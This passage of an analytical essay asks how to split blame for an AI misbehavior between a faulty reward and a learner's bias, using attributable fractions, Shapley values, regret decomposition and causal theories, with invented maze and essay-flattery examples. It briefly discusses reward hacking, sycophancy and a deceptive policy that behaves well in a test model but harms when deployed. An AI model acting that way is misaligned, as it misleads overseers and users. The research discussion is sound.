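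They illustrate this with invented rates of head and neck cancer. Among people who both smoke and drink, there are 12 cases per 100,000 person-years. There would be 3 if these people didn't smoke, so 75 percent of the cases are attributable to smoking. There would be 4 if they didn't drink, so 67 percent are attributable to drinking. The percentages add up to more than 100 because cases that required both smoking and drinking count twice. Cases that require more component causes can count more than twice, so the total has no upper limit.

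Epidemiologists call such a percentage an attributable fraction. As Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, defines it, this is

AF = [P(D) − P(D | no exposure)] / P(D)

where P(D) is the probability of the disease in the whole population. For the original maze agents, the faulty reward has an attributable fraction of (90 − 10)/90, or 89 percent, and the color network has one of (90 − 20)/90, or 78 percent. Their total is 167 percent rather than 176 because we are now dividing by all 90 points, including the 5 that remain after both changes.

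In the original tests with insecure code, either correcting the code or changing the request was enough to prevent almost all of the broad misbehavior, so each would get a share of nearly 100 percent.

Because the fractions overlap, we can't find one by subtracting the other from 100. Rothman and Greenland describe some critics making this mistake in the 1970s, after scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40 percent of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. The critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes already accounted for so much cancer that less than 40 percent was left. Similarly, a developer who learns that the faulty reward accounts for 89 percent of the trips to the bucket shouldn't conclude that the network accounts for at most 11 percent.

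The four rates don't determine the size of the overlap. Suppose we could take the 90 agents that went to the bucket and retrain each one without the faulty reward, without the color network, or without both. Suppose also that removing a fault never sent an agent to the bucket. In the simplest case, 15 agents needed only the faulty reward, 5 needed only the color network, 65 needed both and 5 needed neither. But we would see the same rates if 70 needed both, 10 needed only the faulty reward, 5 needed at least one fault but either was enough, and 5 needed neither. Pearce and Greenland (2023) point out in *On causal and preventive interdependence* that one set of disease rates can likewise fit very different patterns of individual susceptibility.

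According to Levine, an attributable fraction can be read as either the share of a disease that a factor caused or the share that removing the factor would prevent. She rejects the causal reading when several causes act together, partly because the fraction grows when we define the exposure more broadly. If we counted being over 15 as a risk factor for breast cancer, its attributable fraction could be 100 percent, but we would learn nothing from this about what causes the disease. Blaming "the learner" for a misbehavior has the same problem if the learner includes the whole network, since there would be no behavior without a network.

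The preventive reading makes sense only if we specify how we would remove the factor. Levine's example is obesity: persuading people to change their diet and exercise would affect the number of deaths very differently than widespread liposuction would. For the same reason, "changing the bias" is too vague for our table. The 78 percent applies to replacing the color network with this particular shape network.

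### Splitting the interaction in half

If we want the shares to add up and have no reason to prefer an order, we can average each error's share over both orders. This average is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for games in which players cooperate. *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) describes it as a way to evaluate a player's prospects in a game in advance.

The reward's share is 80 points in one order and 15 in the other, for an average of 47.5. The network's share is 5 points in the first order and 70 in the second, for an average of 37.5. These averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to 85 points, with 56 percent attributed to the reward and 44 percent to the network.

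Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

- *Efficiency.* The shares add up to the whole.
- *Symmetry.* Two factors that always make the same difference get the same share.
- *Null player.* A factor that never makes a difference gets nothing.
- *Additivity.* If we add two outcomes together, each factor's share of the total is the sum of its shares of the two outcomes.

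We can see how the axioms work by splitting the 85 points into three parts. The faulty reward adds 15 points with either network, so the network makes no difference to this part and the reward gets all 15. Similarly, the network gets the 5 points it adds under either reward. The remaining 65 points appear only when both faults are present. Efficiency and symmetry require us to split them equally, so each fault gets 32.5. Additivity then lets us add the parts, which gives 15 + 32.5 = 47.5 for the reward and 5 + 32.5 = 37.5 for the network.

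*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states the general rule for the last part. When an outcome requires several factors and has no other source, each factor gets an equal share of the credit. For example, the powder and the water each get half the credit for a cup of instant coffee, however it was made.

### Is the average a fact about the agents?

Repairing the reward lowers the rate by 80 points with the color network and by 15 with the shape network. The Shapley value of the reward repair is the average of the two, 47.5 points. If the laboratory tossed a coin to decide which change to make first, the reward repair would lower the rate by that amount on average, but no single repair in the table does so. *Feature Importance* (2023), which criticizes the use of Shapley values in statistics, asks what "a Shapley value of 7.2" is supposed to mean, and why we should expect importance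 to add up when factors interact.

The coin also doesn't have to be fair. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) treats the Shapley value as one member of a family of rules that differ only in how much weight they give to each order. If p is the weight on repairing the reward first, the reward's share is 15 + 65p points. Depending on p, this is 18 to 94 percent of the drop, and the network's share is always the rest. The value of one half for p comes from the symmetry axiom, not from anything the laboratory measured.

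Efficiency is also an assumption, because it requires the shares to add up to the whole outcome before we have any evidence that the outcome can be divided. Some game theorists have also doubted additivity, calling it "mathematically convenient", according to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020).

The best case for Shapley values is practical. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) recommends them for economic models in which many factors interact. Researchers often have to summarize such models, and reporting the shares from one arbitrary order is worse. Shapley values always add up to the total effect, treat the factors alike and give nothing to a factor that has no effect. When there is no interaction, they give the same answer as the simpler methods. A laboratory that used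 them for all its failures could also compare those failures without defending a new choice of order each time.

Lawyers have a similar reason to use Shapley values. When several people cause damage together, a court may have to divide the compensation among them, and the payments have to add up to the amount owed. *The Shapley Value and Apportionment among Multiple Tortfeasors* (Ferey, 2015) argues that the Shapley value's axioms fit the basic principles of private law, and offers the value as an alternative to reasoning about causation. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) uses a weighted version that also accounts for how responsible each person was.

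I think these arguments justify the Shapley value as a convention for dividing a bill. If two teams had to share the cost of retraining the maze agents, 56 and 44 percent would be a reasonable split. But the even division of the 65 points comes from the axioms, so the percentages don't measure how much each error contributed to the trips to the bucket.

The average can also hide that a change helps under one reward and hurts under the other. Suppose the laboratory tries a different network, which goes to the bucket 40 percent of the time with the faulty reward and 20 percent of the time with the repaired one. Changing to this network lowers the rate by 50 points if the reward is still faulty, but raises it by 10 points if the laboratory has already repaired the reward. The Shapley value for the change is (50 − 10)/2 = 20 points. A network that lowered the rate by 30 points under the faulty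 reward and 10 under the repaired one would get the same value, although it would help under either reward. For this reason, Quintero and colleagues object to averaging their two reference groups.

### Choosing another network for comparison

All these shares depend on which network the laboratory chose as the good one. The next table compares the shape network with two other invented replacements, keeping the original agents and the two rewards the same.

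| Replacement network | Rate with faulty reward | Rate with repaired reward | Reward's share if repaired first | Reward's share if repaired second | Reward's Shapley share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape network | 20% | 5% | 94% | 18% | 56% |
| Network X | 60% | 8% | 98% | 63% | 80% |
| Network Y | 6% | 2% | 91% | 5% | 48% |

The original failure looks mostly like an objective error when network X is the comparison, but the color network gets slightly more than half of the blame when the comparison is network Y. Averaging over the orders doesn't remove this dependence, because the Shapley value divides the difference between the original agents and whatever agents we compare them with. Audoly and colleagues likewise point out that their decomposition is relative to a reference model.

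Some reference groups are easy to justify, such as nonsmokers in a study of smoking, but Pearce and Greenland note that there is often no correct one for factors such as gender or ethnicity. Inductive bias seems more like gender or ethnicity, since every network has one. The laboratory could use the best available network as its reference, but the shares would then change whenever a better one came out. The choice of reference is also unclear for the reward, because developers could repair it in more than one way.

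### When every order agrees

The order stops mattering if the interaction term is zero. Here is another invented table with the same drop of 85 points:

| | Color network | Shape network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty reward | 90% | 55% |
| Repaired reward | 40% | 5% |

Repairing the reward now removes 50 points with either network, and changing the network removes 35 points with either reward. Both orders give the reward 59 percent of the drop and the network 41 percent, and so does the Shapley value. The two separate effects add up to exactly 85. (Whether there is an interaction can depend on the scale, and these shares still depend on the choice of shape network.)

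To test for an interaction, an experimenter has to fill in all four cells, which medical researchers call a factorial design. For example, *Effects of intravenous human albumin, enteral cilostazol, and combination therapy* compares patients with a type of brain hemorrhage who received one treatment, the other, both or neither. It defines the interaction as the reduction in risk from both treatments together, minus the reductions from each alone. For the repairs in our original table, this is 85 − 80 − 70 = −65. The sign is negative because we are now adding repairs instead of faults, and each repair leaves less for the other to fix.

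The experimenter also needs enough agents to distinguish a real interaction from chance. If each cell has n independently trained agents, the standard error of the interaction term is

√[Σ p(1 − p) / n]

where p is the rate in a cell and the sum is over the four cells. With 100 agents in each cell of the original table, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 65 ± 12 points, so the interaction is unmistakable.

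Showing that there is no interaction is harder. With 100 agents in each cell of the additive table, the interval for the interaction is about 0 ± 15 points, so the experimenter couldn't rule out an interaction of 10 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would require about 960 agents per cell, or nearly 4,000 in all. That may be practical for small maze agents, but not for large language models. Pearce and Greenland report the same difficulty in epidemiology, where studies of the usual size often have too little statistical power to detect departures from additivity.

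Even a precisely estimated interaction of zero applies only to the average. Pearce and Greenland imagine two people and two exposures. One person gets ill from either exposure, while the other gets ill only from both together. Each exposure alone makes half of the group ill and the combination makes everyone ill, so the effects appear additive. The rates would be the same if one person reacted only to the first exposure and the other only to the second, with no interaction in anyone.

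Researchers can look for such hidden interactions by using the same random numbers in all four cells and comparing the results one agent at a time. This works well when the cells differ in reward but less well when they differ in network. If the two networks have different architectures, the same random numbers produce unrelated starting weights, so it is unclear which agent in one cell corresponds to which in another.

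## Are there cases in which exact shares exist?

We couldn't divide the maze agents' 85 points without choosing an order, because the effects of the reward and the network weren't additive. They are additive in a common method of training language models and in a way of accounting for the value that a badly trained policy loses.

### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Developers who train a language model on a reward often add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. For each prompt x, training then tries to maximize

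Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β KL(π‖π₀)

Here π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, π(y|x) is the same probability after training, r is the reward, and the sum is over all possible answers. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over the trained model's answers. It is 0 if the two models give each answer with the same probability and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

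To find the best policy, suppose we move a tiny amount of probability onto an answer y. For each unit of probability, the score changes by

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] − β

If this were higher for one answer than for another, we could raise the score by moving probability from the lower one to the higher one. At the optimum it must therefore be the same for every answer. Solving for π gives

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

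where ∝ means "is proportional to". *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes this as keeping the starting policy but tilting it by the reward. There is only one optimum, as Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, proves, because any other policy scores lower by β times its KL divergence from this one.

Now compare a bad answer b with a good answer g. The constant of proportionality cancels, leaving

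log[π(b|x)/π(g|x)] = log[π₀(b|x)/π₀(g|x)] + [r(x, b) − r(x, g)]/β

The logarithm of such a ratio is its log-odds. The trained model's log-odds are the starting model's log-odds plus the reward difference divided by β. A given reward difference adds the same amount whatever the starting model, so there is no interaction. Both parts are also in the same unit, whereas Sober found no common unit for genes and environment. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the starting model as a prior and the reward as evidence, and Bayesian updating likewise adds the contribution of the evidence to the prior log-odds.

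### A worked example

Suppose there are only two possible answers, β is 0.1, and a faulty reward scores the bad answer 0.3 higher than the good one. The reward then adds 0.3/0.1 = 3 to the log-odds of the bad answer. The table shows the chance of the bad answer for two starting models, with the log-odds in brackets.

| | Careful starting model | Careless starting model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward scores both answers equally | 1% (−4.6) | 10% (−2.2) |
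| Faulty reward | 16.9% (−1.6) | 69.1% (0.8) |

The log-odds rise by 5.4 from the top left cell to the bottom right. The reward adds 3 of this and the starting model adds 2.4, so the reward's share is 56 percent, whichever we change first.

The rise in probability is 68.1 percentage points. Changing the reward adds 15.9 of those points (23 percent) if we do it first and 59.1 (87 percent) if we do it last.

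A good argument for using log-odds is that the training objective itself contains the logarithm, and β is the rate at which the objective exchanges reward for log-odds. A logarithm can turn many products into sums, but we didn't choose this scale just to remove the interaction.

Still, people who receive bad answers care how many there are. If the careless model answers 1,000 times after training on the faulty reward, about 691 answers are bad. There would have been 100 with an even-handed reward, and 169 with the careful starting model. The 56 percent is an exact share of a change in the model's tendency, measured in log-odds. It doesn't give either of those numbers, and it doesn't divide the 691 bad answers between the reward and the starting model.

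### Shares still need a comparison

The reward's share also depends on the careful model used for comparison. If that model had given the bad answer 5 percent of the time instead of 1 percent, the reward's share would have been 80 percent. At 0.1 percent, it would have been 39 percent.

The shares also depend on which reward we compare the faulty one with. The table uses a reward that scores both answers equally, but a correct reward would presumably score the bad answer lower. If it scored the bad answer 0.3 lower, replacing it with the faulty reward would add 6 to the log-odds, and the reward's share would be 71 percent. Halving β with the table's comparison reward would also give 71 percent, because the faulty reward would then add 6 instead of 3.

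We can avoid these choices by looking only at the model we have, but the result can't sensibly be reported as percentages. The model's log-odds of 0.8 are the sum of −2.2 from the starting model and 3 from the reward, and no other model comes into this calculation. As shares of 0.8, these are −274 percent and 374 percent, because the starting model favored the good answer and the reward favored the bad one. The contributions themselves are exact, as they are when two forces pull a particle in opposite directions.

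A reward may also be partly right. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats a faulty reward as a weighted sum of an answer's real acceptability and a spurious feature that training happens to reward. Each part of the reward difference, divided by β, adds its own amount to the log-odds. For example, real acceptability might subtract 1 while the spurious feature adds 4, for a total of 3. If we could separate the two parts, we could measure the fault's contribution as well as the whole reward's.

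### Many ways to give a bad answer

So far we have considered only one bad answer, but the same lie can be worded in many ways. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that the addition still works for groups of answers if the reward is 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one. Training then adds 1/β to the log-odds of a right answer. To reach 90 percent right answers, 1/β must be about 4.4 if the starting model is right 10 percent of the time, 2.2 if it is right half the time, and 0 if it is already right 90 percent of the time.

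If rewards vary within a group, the interaction returns. Suppose the starting model lies 10 percent of the time, using one of two wordings, and the faulty reward adds 3 to the log-odds of only one wording against the honest answer. If the starting model uses that wording in 9 percent of its answers and the other in 1 percent, training adds about 2.9 to the log-odds of lying. If the percentages are swapped, it adds only about 1.1. The reward and the starting rate of lying are the same in both cases, so we can't work out the reward's contribution to lying without knowing how often the starting model uses each wording.

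### Real training and new prompts

The formula describes the exact optimum, which a real network may not reach. Dymetman distinguishes between a network that cannot represent the optimum and a training algorithm that fails to find it.

A small example shows how much the network's limits can matter. A model produced sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and received a reward if the last symbol matched the first. Its choice of the last symbol could depend only on the middle one. Nine of the 27 sequences earned the reward, and with 1/β = 5 the formula gives nearly half of the probability to the six whose middle symbol differs from the other two. The trained model instead put 97 percent of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. With 1/β = 10, it produced 000 in 97 percent of cases. The formula does not account for this concentration because it has no term for what the network can represent.

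Developers also often stop training early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that using an explicit KL penalty often differs little in practice from stopping once the model has moved a certain distance. Some recent methods omit the penalty. As β approaches 0, the reward's contribution to the log-odds grows without limit, and at 0 we can't calculate it.

The most serious limit is that we can't use the formula to predict how training will change a network's answers to new prompts. The objective is an average over the training prompts, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) splits it into an independent problem for each one, so a policy's answers to other prompts don't affect its score. In practice, training still changes those answers, because the same weights produce all of the network's answers. The usual examples of generalization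 error, such as the agent that ran past the coin, occur in new situations like these.

The starting model's term instead measures a tendency left by earlier training. It appears in the formula only because the developers put the KL penalty in the objective. We can therefore describe the 56 and 44 percent as a division between two parts of the objective, even though one part comes from the learner's starting weights.

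### Dividing the lost value

A more general approach measures how much value a policy loses, by the designers' own standard. Let V be the true value of a policy to its designers. Let π\* be the policy with the highest true value, π_D the policy that is best by the design objective, and π̂ the policy that training actually produces. Then

V(π\*) − V(π̂) = [V(π\*) − V(π_D)] + [V(π_D) − V(π̂)]

The left side is the regret, the total value lost. We can call the first bracket the objective loss, because it is what the designers would lose by optimizing the design objective perfectly. The second is the learning loss, which arises because the learned policy differs from that optimum. The two always add up to the regret, since V(π_D) cancels. This decomposition holds for any kind of training, in new situations as well as old ones, and doesn't require a KL penalty.

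But either error can partly cancel the other. Suppose R rewards the maze agent for entering any door, including cupboard doors. Leaving the maze by the best route is worth 10 to the designers, and walking into the nearest cupboard is worth 2. An agent with poor eyesight misses many of the cupboards and often reaches the exit by accident, so its policy is worth 6 on average. Its regret is 10 − 6 = 4. The objective loss is 10 − 2 = 8 and the learning loss is 2 − 6 = −4, so their "shares" of the regret are 200 percent and −100 percent.

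The arithmetic is correct, and the negative number is informative, because the agent's value would fall from 6 to 2 if the designers gave it perfect eyesight and left the reward alone. But −100 percent can't be a portion of what went wrong.

### How often do errors cancel?

This kind of cancellation happens in simulations. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues generated many small environments, each with a true reward and a series of imperfect substitutes, and optimized each substitute more and more strongly. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell. In those cases, an agent that stops near the peak has a negative learning loss, because it earns more true reward than a perfect optimizer of the same substitute. The researchers used this finding to design a rule for stopping early.

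The two losses can cancel to a large degree. In Marklund and colleagues' three-state example, the best policy earns a true reward of about 0.97 per step, while perfect optimization of the learned reward earns −1. An agent that never left the common state would earn 0. Its objective loss would be about 1.97 and its learning loss −1.

A reward that differs from the designers' goal can also compensate for a weakness in the learner. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, simulated a bird looking for worms at the ends of three corridors. Whenever the bird ate a worm, another appeared in a different corridor. The bird could see a worm only when it reached the worm's location, and had no memory of where it had looked. The designers wanted it to eat as many worms as possible.

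| Bird | Worms per step |
| --- | --- |
| Moves at random | 0.0060 |
| Rewarded only for eating worms | 0.0000086 |
| Rewarded mostly for actions it hasn't taken recently | 0.0745 |
| Can keep track of where it has looked | 0.1153 |

The limited bird did far worse than a random one when its reward was exactly what its designers cared about. It did much better with a reward for variety, which made it search the corridors systematically. In a related experiment, the bird could see everything but plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Changing the reward helped most at intermediate planning depths. It didn't help once the bird could plan at least eight steps ahead, which was far enough to reach any worm.

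The regret of the bird with the reward for variety is 0.1153 − 0.0745 = 0.0408, if we treat the bird that keeps track as the best possible. Its objective loss can't be negative, because no policy has a higher true value than the best one. So under this accounting, we can't credit the improvement to the changed reward.

We could instead start with the limited bird and the designers' own reward. The bird's limits then add 0.1153 of regret and changing the reward removes 0.0745, so the shares are about 283 percent for the bird's limits and −183 percent for the reward. Here too, the shares depend on the order in which we introduce the errors. The usual formula only appears to avoid this dependence because it always introduces the objective error first.

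Razin and colleagues found a milder case with language models. They used one reward model as the true reward and trained others to imitate it. For the first couple of passes through the training data, training on a less accurate imitation raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward, because the imitation scored the likely answers further apart. But with longer training on the imitation, the true reward leveled off sooner and could decline. The inaccuracy therefore increased or reduced the regret depending on when the researchers stopped training.

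Measuring losses with the design objective doesn't always avoid negative parts. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) divides a learner's loss, measured this way, into three errors. Approximation error arises because the network can't represent the best solution, estimation error because the training data are only a sample, and optimization error because training stops short. The paper describes all three as nonnegative, but optimization error is negative when a network that stops training early does better on new data than one that fits the training data as closely as possible. The paper also keeps misspecification separate, and warns that a limit on the loss measured by the design objective doesn't limit the loss measured by the designers' true goal. For the agent with poor eyesight, these two losses move in opposite directions.

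### The value of a policy that nobody trained

To calculate the objective loss, we need V(π_D), the true value of a perfect optimizer of the design objective. Training doesn't usually produce this policy, and what the policy would do may depend on rewards that nobody gave.

The two maze teams ended up with identical networks, although one used R, the reward for doors, and the other used R′, the reward for red things. If reaching a door is worth 10 and anything else is worth 0, both agents lose 10 in a maze with blue doors, because they go to a red object instead. A perfect optimizer of R would reach a door, so the first team has an objective loss of 0 and a learning loss of 10. A perfect optimizer of R′ would go to the red object, so the second team has an objective loss of 10 and a learning loss of 0. The whole loss therefore moves from one part of the regret to the other, even though the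 agents are identical.

If we defined π_D using only the training mazes, heading for doors and heading for red things would both be optimal, and the objective loss could be 0 or 10 depending on which we called π_D. Maier and colleagues likewise say that estimation error can count as a second source of misspecification, since a finite sample specifies the objective on only some of the possible inputs.

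A KL penalty makes the optimum unique for each training prompt, but it also brings the starting model into the objective loss. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves that, if we subtract the penalty from the true value as well, the loss from perfectly optimizing a wrong reward is

β KL(π_wrong‖π_right)

where π_wrong and π_right are the optimal policies for the wrong and right rewards. In the two-answer example, suppose the right reward scores the bad answer 0.3 lower than the good one, and the wrong reward scores it 0.3 higher. The objective loss is about 0.30 with the careless starting model but only about 0.08 with the careful one. The fault in the reward is the same in both cases, so even the part of the regret that we assign to the objective depends on the learner.

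### Dalrymple's two conditions

The split is most useful for planning, which doesn't require calculating shares. In *Reframing inner alignment* (2022), David Dalrymple (davidad) proposed replacing outer and inner alignment with two tasks, an idea he credited to John Wentworth. *Reward specification* means finding a function J that scores policies so that every policy with a nearly optimal score is acceptable. *Adequate policy learning* means finding a policy whose score is nearly optimal.

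Suppose every policy within ε of the best possible score is safe. Then, if training produces such a policy with probability above p, it produces a safe policy with probability above p.

Canceling errors can't mislead anyone who follows this plan. The reward for entering any door fails the first condition because its perfect optimizer walks into a cupboard, even though an agent with poor eyesight succeeds by accident. The plan also addresses Maier and colleagues' warning. We normally can't infer anything about the true goal from a small loss on the design objective, but here the first condition requires every policy with a small loss to be acceptable.

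In this plan, J scores a policy on everything it would do, including in rare situations that never come up in training. As in Hubinger's definition, a deceptive policy therefore loses score for any harm it would do, and J doesn't have to detect the deception. But training can check only a sample of situations, so Dalrymple wants mathematical guarantees that a policy's score is nearly optimal. These guarantees require a formal model of the world.

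Erik Jenner, a commenter, objected that a policy might notice a difference between this model and reality, then behave well in the model, earn a high score and still do great harm when deployed. Dalrymple accepted this vulnerability but conjectured, without proof, that the risk would be roughly proportional to the model's inaccuracy, so that a 1 percent error could add only about a 1 percent chance of failure. Alex Turner thought it extremely probable that some policies could score well on J while doing harm. Dalrymple replied that this was true for most functions, but that it would be a fault in J, and so a failure of reward specification.

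A more basic objection is that a reward doesn't have to describe what its designers want. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* compares a loss function to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. The bird is an example. A perfect optimizer of its reward for variety might pay little attention to worms, and the reward would then fail Dalrymple's first condition. But that reward was much better for the limited bird than the one that passed. Dalrymple agrees that the two conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and calls them "just one possible kind of decomposition". A system can therefore fail one or both of them and still behave well. If it fails both and behaves badly, the conditions identify two things to correct, but they don't measure how much of the behavior came from each.

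## What do theories of causation say when both errors are present?

Someone investigating a failure may only need to know which error caused it, not how large a share each error had. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists call this a question of *actual causation*, which concerns the causes of particular events, such as last week's forest fire, rather than general claims, such as that lightning causes fires. Their theories agree when every factor was necessary for the outcome, but disagree when one factor could have produced the outcome without the other, which can happen when a faulty reward and a bad bias are both present.

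### Three ways to learn flattery

Suppose a developer trains a language model to comment on users' essays, and the model ends up praising bad ones. The reward is faulty because the raters who score the comments prefer praise to accuracy. The learner is biased because it learns to praise everything more readily than it learns to judge each essay. The alternatives are a repaired reward, with raters who score comments only on accuracy, and a blunt learner, which more readily learns to judge each essay.

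The flattery may occur only when both errors are present, which we can call *joint necessity*. Suppose many training essays are bad, so accurate raters would soon have corrected a habit of praising everything. Suppose also that a blunt learner would never praise a bad essay during training, and so would never discover that the raters like such praise. Correcting either error would then prevent the flattery.

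In *overdetermination*, either error would have been enough to cause the behavior. Suppose nearly all the training essays are good. A learner biased toward praise could then praise everything and still earn almost the full reward from accurate raters. But the actual raters prefer warmer comments on every essay, so even a blunt learner would learn to praise everything, and correcting only one of the errors would not change the behavior.

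In *preemption*, one error produces the flattery, and the other would have produced it if the first had been absent. Suppose training lasts 10,000 steps, and the raters' preference turns the model into a flatterer by step 1,000. If the raters had been accurate, the bias would have done the same by step 8,000. This slower process never takes place because the model already praises everything.

| | Joint necessity | Overdetermination | Preemption |
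| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty reward, biased learner | Flatters | Flatters | Flatters from step 1,000 |
| Repaired reward, biased learner | Doesn't flatter | Flatters | Flatters from step 8,000 |
| Faulty reward, blunt learner | Doesn't flatter | Flatters | Flatters from step 1,000 |
| Repaired reward, blunt learner | Doesn't flatter | Doesn't flatter | Doesn't flatter |

Without the dates, the last two columns would be identical. So even a complete norm of reaction can't distinguish overdetermination from preemption if it records only how the finished models behave.

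There is some evidence of joint necessity in real training. In an experiment reported in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers deliberately gave the automated judge a bias, such as a preference for answers that praise themselves. Models learned to exploit that preference on both datasets, but in two other settings the bias had no such effect. The researchers hypothesize that the favored behavior was so rare there that the model would have needed much more training to discover it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training makes a model more sycophantic when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the starting model's high-scoring answers, a condition that involves both the reward and the starting model.

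### Would the model have flattered anyway?

We asked earlier, for each error, whether the agent would have gone to the red bucket without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and courts use it widely. By this test, both errors are causes under joint necessity, but neither is a cause under overdetermination or preemption, because the other error would have produced the same behavior anyway.

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) gives the standard examples of this problem. In one, lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned the forest down. By the but-for test, neither caused the fire. In the other, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Most people would say Suzy's throw broke the bottle, but her throw also fails the test.

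In 1973, the philosopher David Lewis proposed looking for a chain of events in which each link passes the but-for test. In the preemption case, the middle event can be the habit of praise present at step 9,000, which would not have existed without the faulty reward. If the habit had vanished then, the bias would have had only 1,000 steps to create a new one. We can suppose that is too few, so the finished model would not have flattered. Both links hold, so the faulty reward is a cause, but the bias isn't because no such chain starts from it.

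This works only if we treat the habit that the reward produced and the habit that the bias would have produced as different events. If the middle event is just that the model has some habit of praise at step 9,000, it would have happened without the faulty reward, and the chain breaks. Chains don't help with Suzy either, because if her rock had vanished at any moment before it hit, Billy's would still have broken the bottle. And if two errors act at the same time and either would be enough alone, we can't find a chain from either of them.

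### Sufficient sets

Legal scholars have a different test, NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), which Hart and Honoré first described and Richard Wright developed. A factor is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual events that was sufficient for the outcome and would not have been sufficient without that factor.

Under joint necessity, the sufficient set contains both errors, and each is a necessary element of it. Under overdetermination, the faulty reward and the bias are each sufficient alone, so both are causes, which seems better than saying that neither is. But under preemption, the bias is also sufficient for flattery by step 10,000, so it seems to be a cause even though it never produced any flattery.

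Wright considered a similar case, in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea and David shoots Pamela dead before the poison can work. He argued that the poison would be a cause only if Pamela was still alive when it took effect. We could likewise require that the model not already be a flatterer when the bias takes effect. Halpern objects that the poisoned tea was sufficient for Pamela's death without the extra condition, because she would die whether or not she was alive when the poison took effect. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) also points out the underlying difficulty, which is that the test doesn't define "sufficient".

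*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) formalizes the test as a chain of events, each a necessary element of a set that is directly sufficient for the next. The bias could lead to the final flattery only by producing a habit, and it never produced one, so on this version the bias isn't a cause.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, start from a causal model, which is a list of variables with an equation for each. Let R be 1 if the reward is faulty, B be 1 if the learner is biased, and F be 1 if the finished model flatters. Under joint necessity, F = min(R, B), so F is 1 only if both errors are present. Under overdetermination, F = max(R, B), so one is enough. Preemption needs two more variables, E for an early habit of praise and L for a late one:

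- E = R
- L = 1 if B = 1 and E = 0; otherwise L = 0
- F = max(E, L)

The 2005 version of the definition applies the but-for test after changing some of the other variables. When the flattery is overdetermined, we can set B, the bias, to 0. The flattery then depends on R, so R, the faulty reward, is a cause. Setting R to 0 instead shows that the bias is also a cause.

Without some limit on these changes, the bias would also count as a cause under preemption, because we could set R to 0. The definition therefore requires that, after the change, the factor would still produce the outcome even if we hold other variables on its path at their actual values. The late habit never formed, so the actual value of L is 0. If we set R to 0 and hold L at 0, the model doesn't flatter despite its bias. Under this definition, then, the faulty reward is a cause and the bias isn't.

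Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposes a simpler rule under which we may hold other variables at their actual values while we remove the factor, but not change them. Under preemption, the flattery disappears when we hold L at 0 and remove the faulty reward. Under overdetermination, removing either error alone never makes the flattery disappear, so the two errors together are the cause, and each is only part of it.

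| Test | Joint necessity | Overdetermination | Preemption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| But-for | Both | Neither | Neither |
| Lewis's chains | Both | Neither | Reward |
| NESS, as first stated | Both | Both | Both |
| NESS, as a chain | Both | Both | Reward |
| Halpern-Pearl, 2005 | Both | Both | Reward |
| Halpern, 2015 | Both | The pair together | Reward |

The verdicts also depend on which variables we include. If we leave E and L out of the preemption case, its equation becomes F = max(R, B), the same as for overdetermination.

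The opposite is possible too. Suppose a developer who cares only about whether the reward was involved adds one variable, N, to an overdetermined case. N is 1 if the model flatters because of the bias alone, and F = max(R, N). Since the reward is faulty, N's actual value is 0. If we hold N at 0 and remove the faulty reward, the flattery disappears, so the reward becomes the only cause. Halpern discusses a forest fire with the same structure and considers this result a strength, because the choice of variables reflects what the modeler cares about. But these equations are equivalent to the ones for preemption, so two developers could agree on every fact about the training and on the definition of a cause, and still disagree about whether the bias was a cause.

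Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition of causation is the right one, and thinks the best we can do is show that a definition is useful. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) compares twelve formal definitions.

### Degrees of responsibility

Under the 2005 definition, both errors are causes whether the flattery needed both or only one. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, distinguish such cases by giving each cause a degree of responsibility,

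1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes we have to make before the outcome depends on that cause. A factor that isn't a cause gets 0. For example, if a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters has a degree of 1, because the result depends on each of their votes. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others have to switch sides before one supporter's vote matters, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6.

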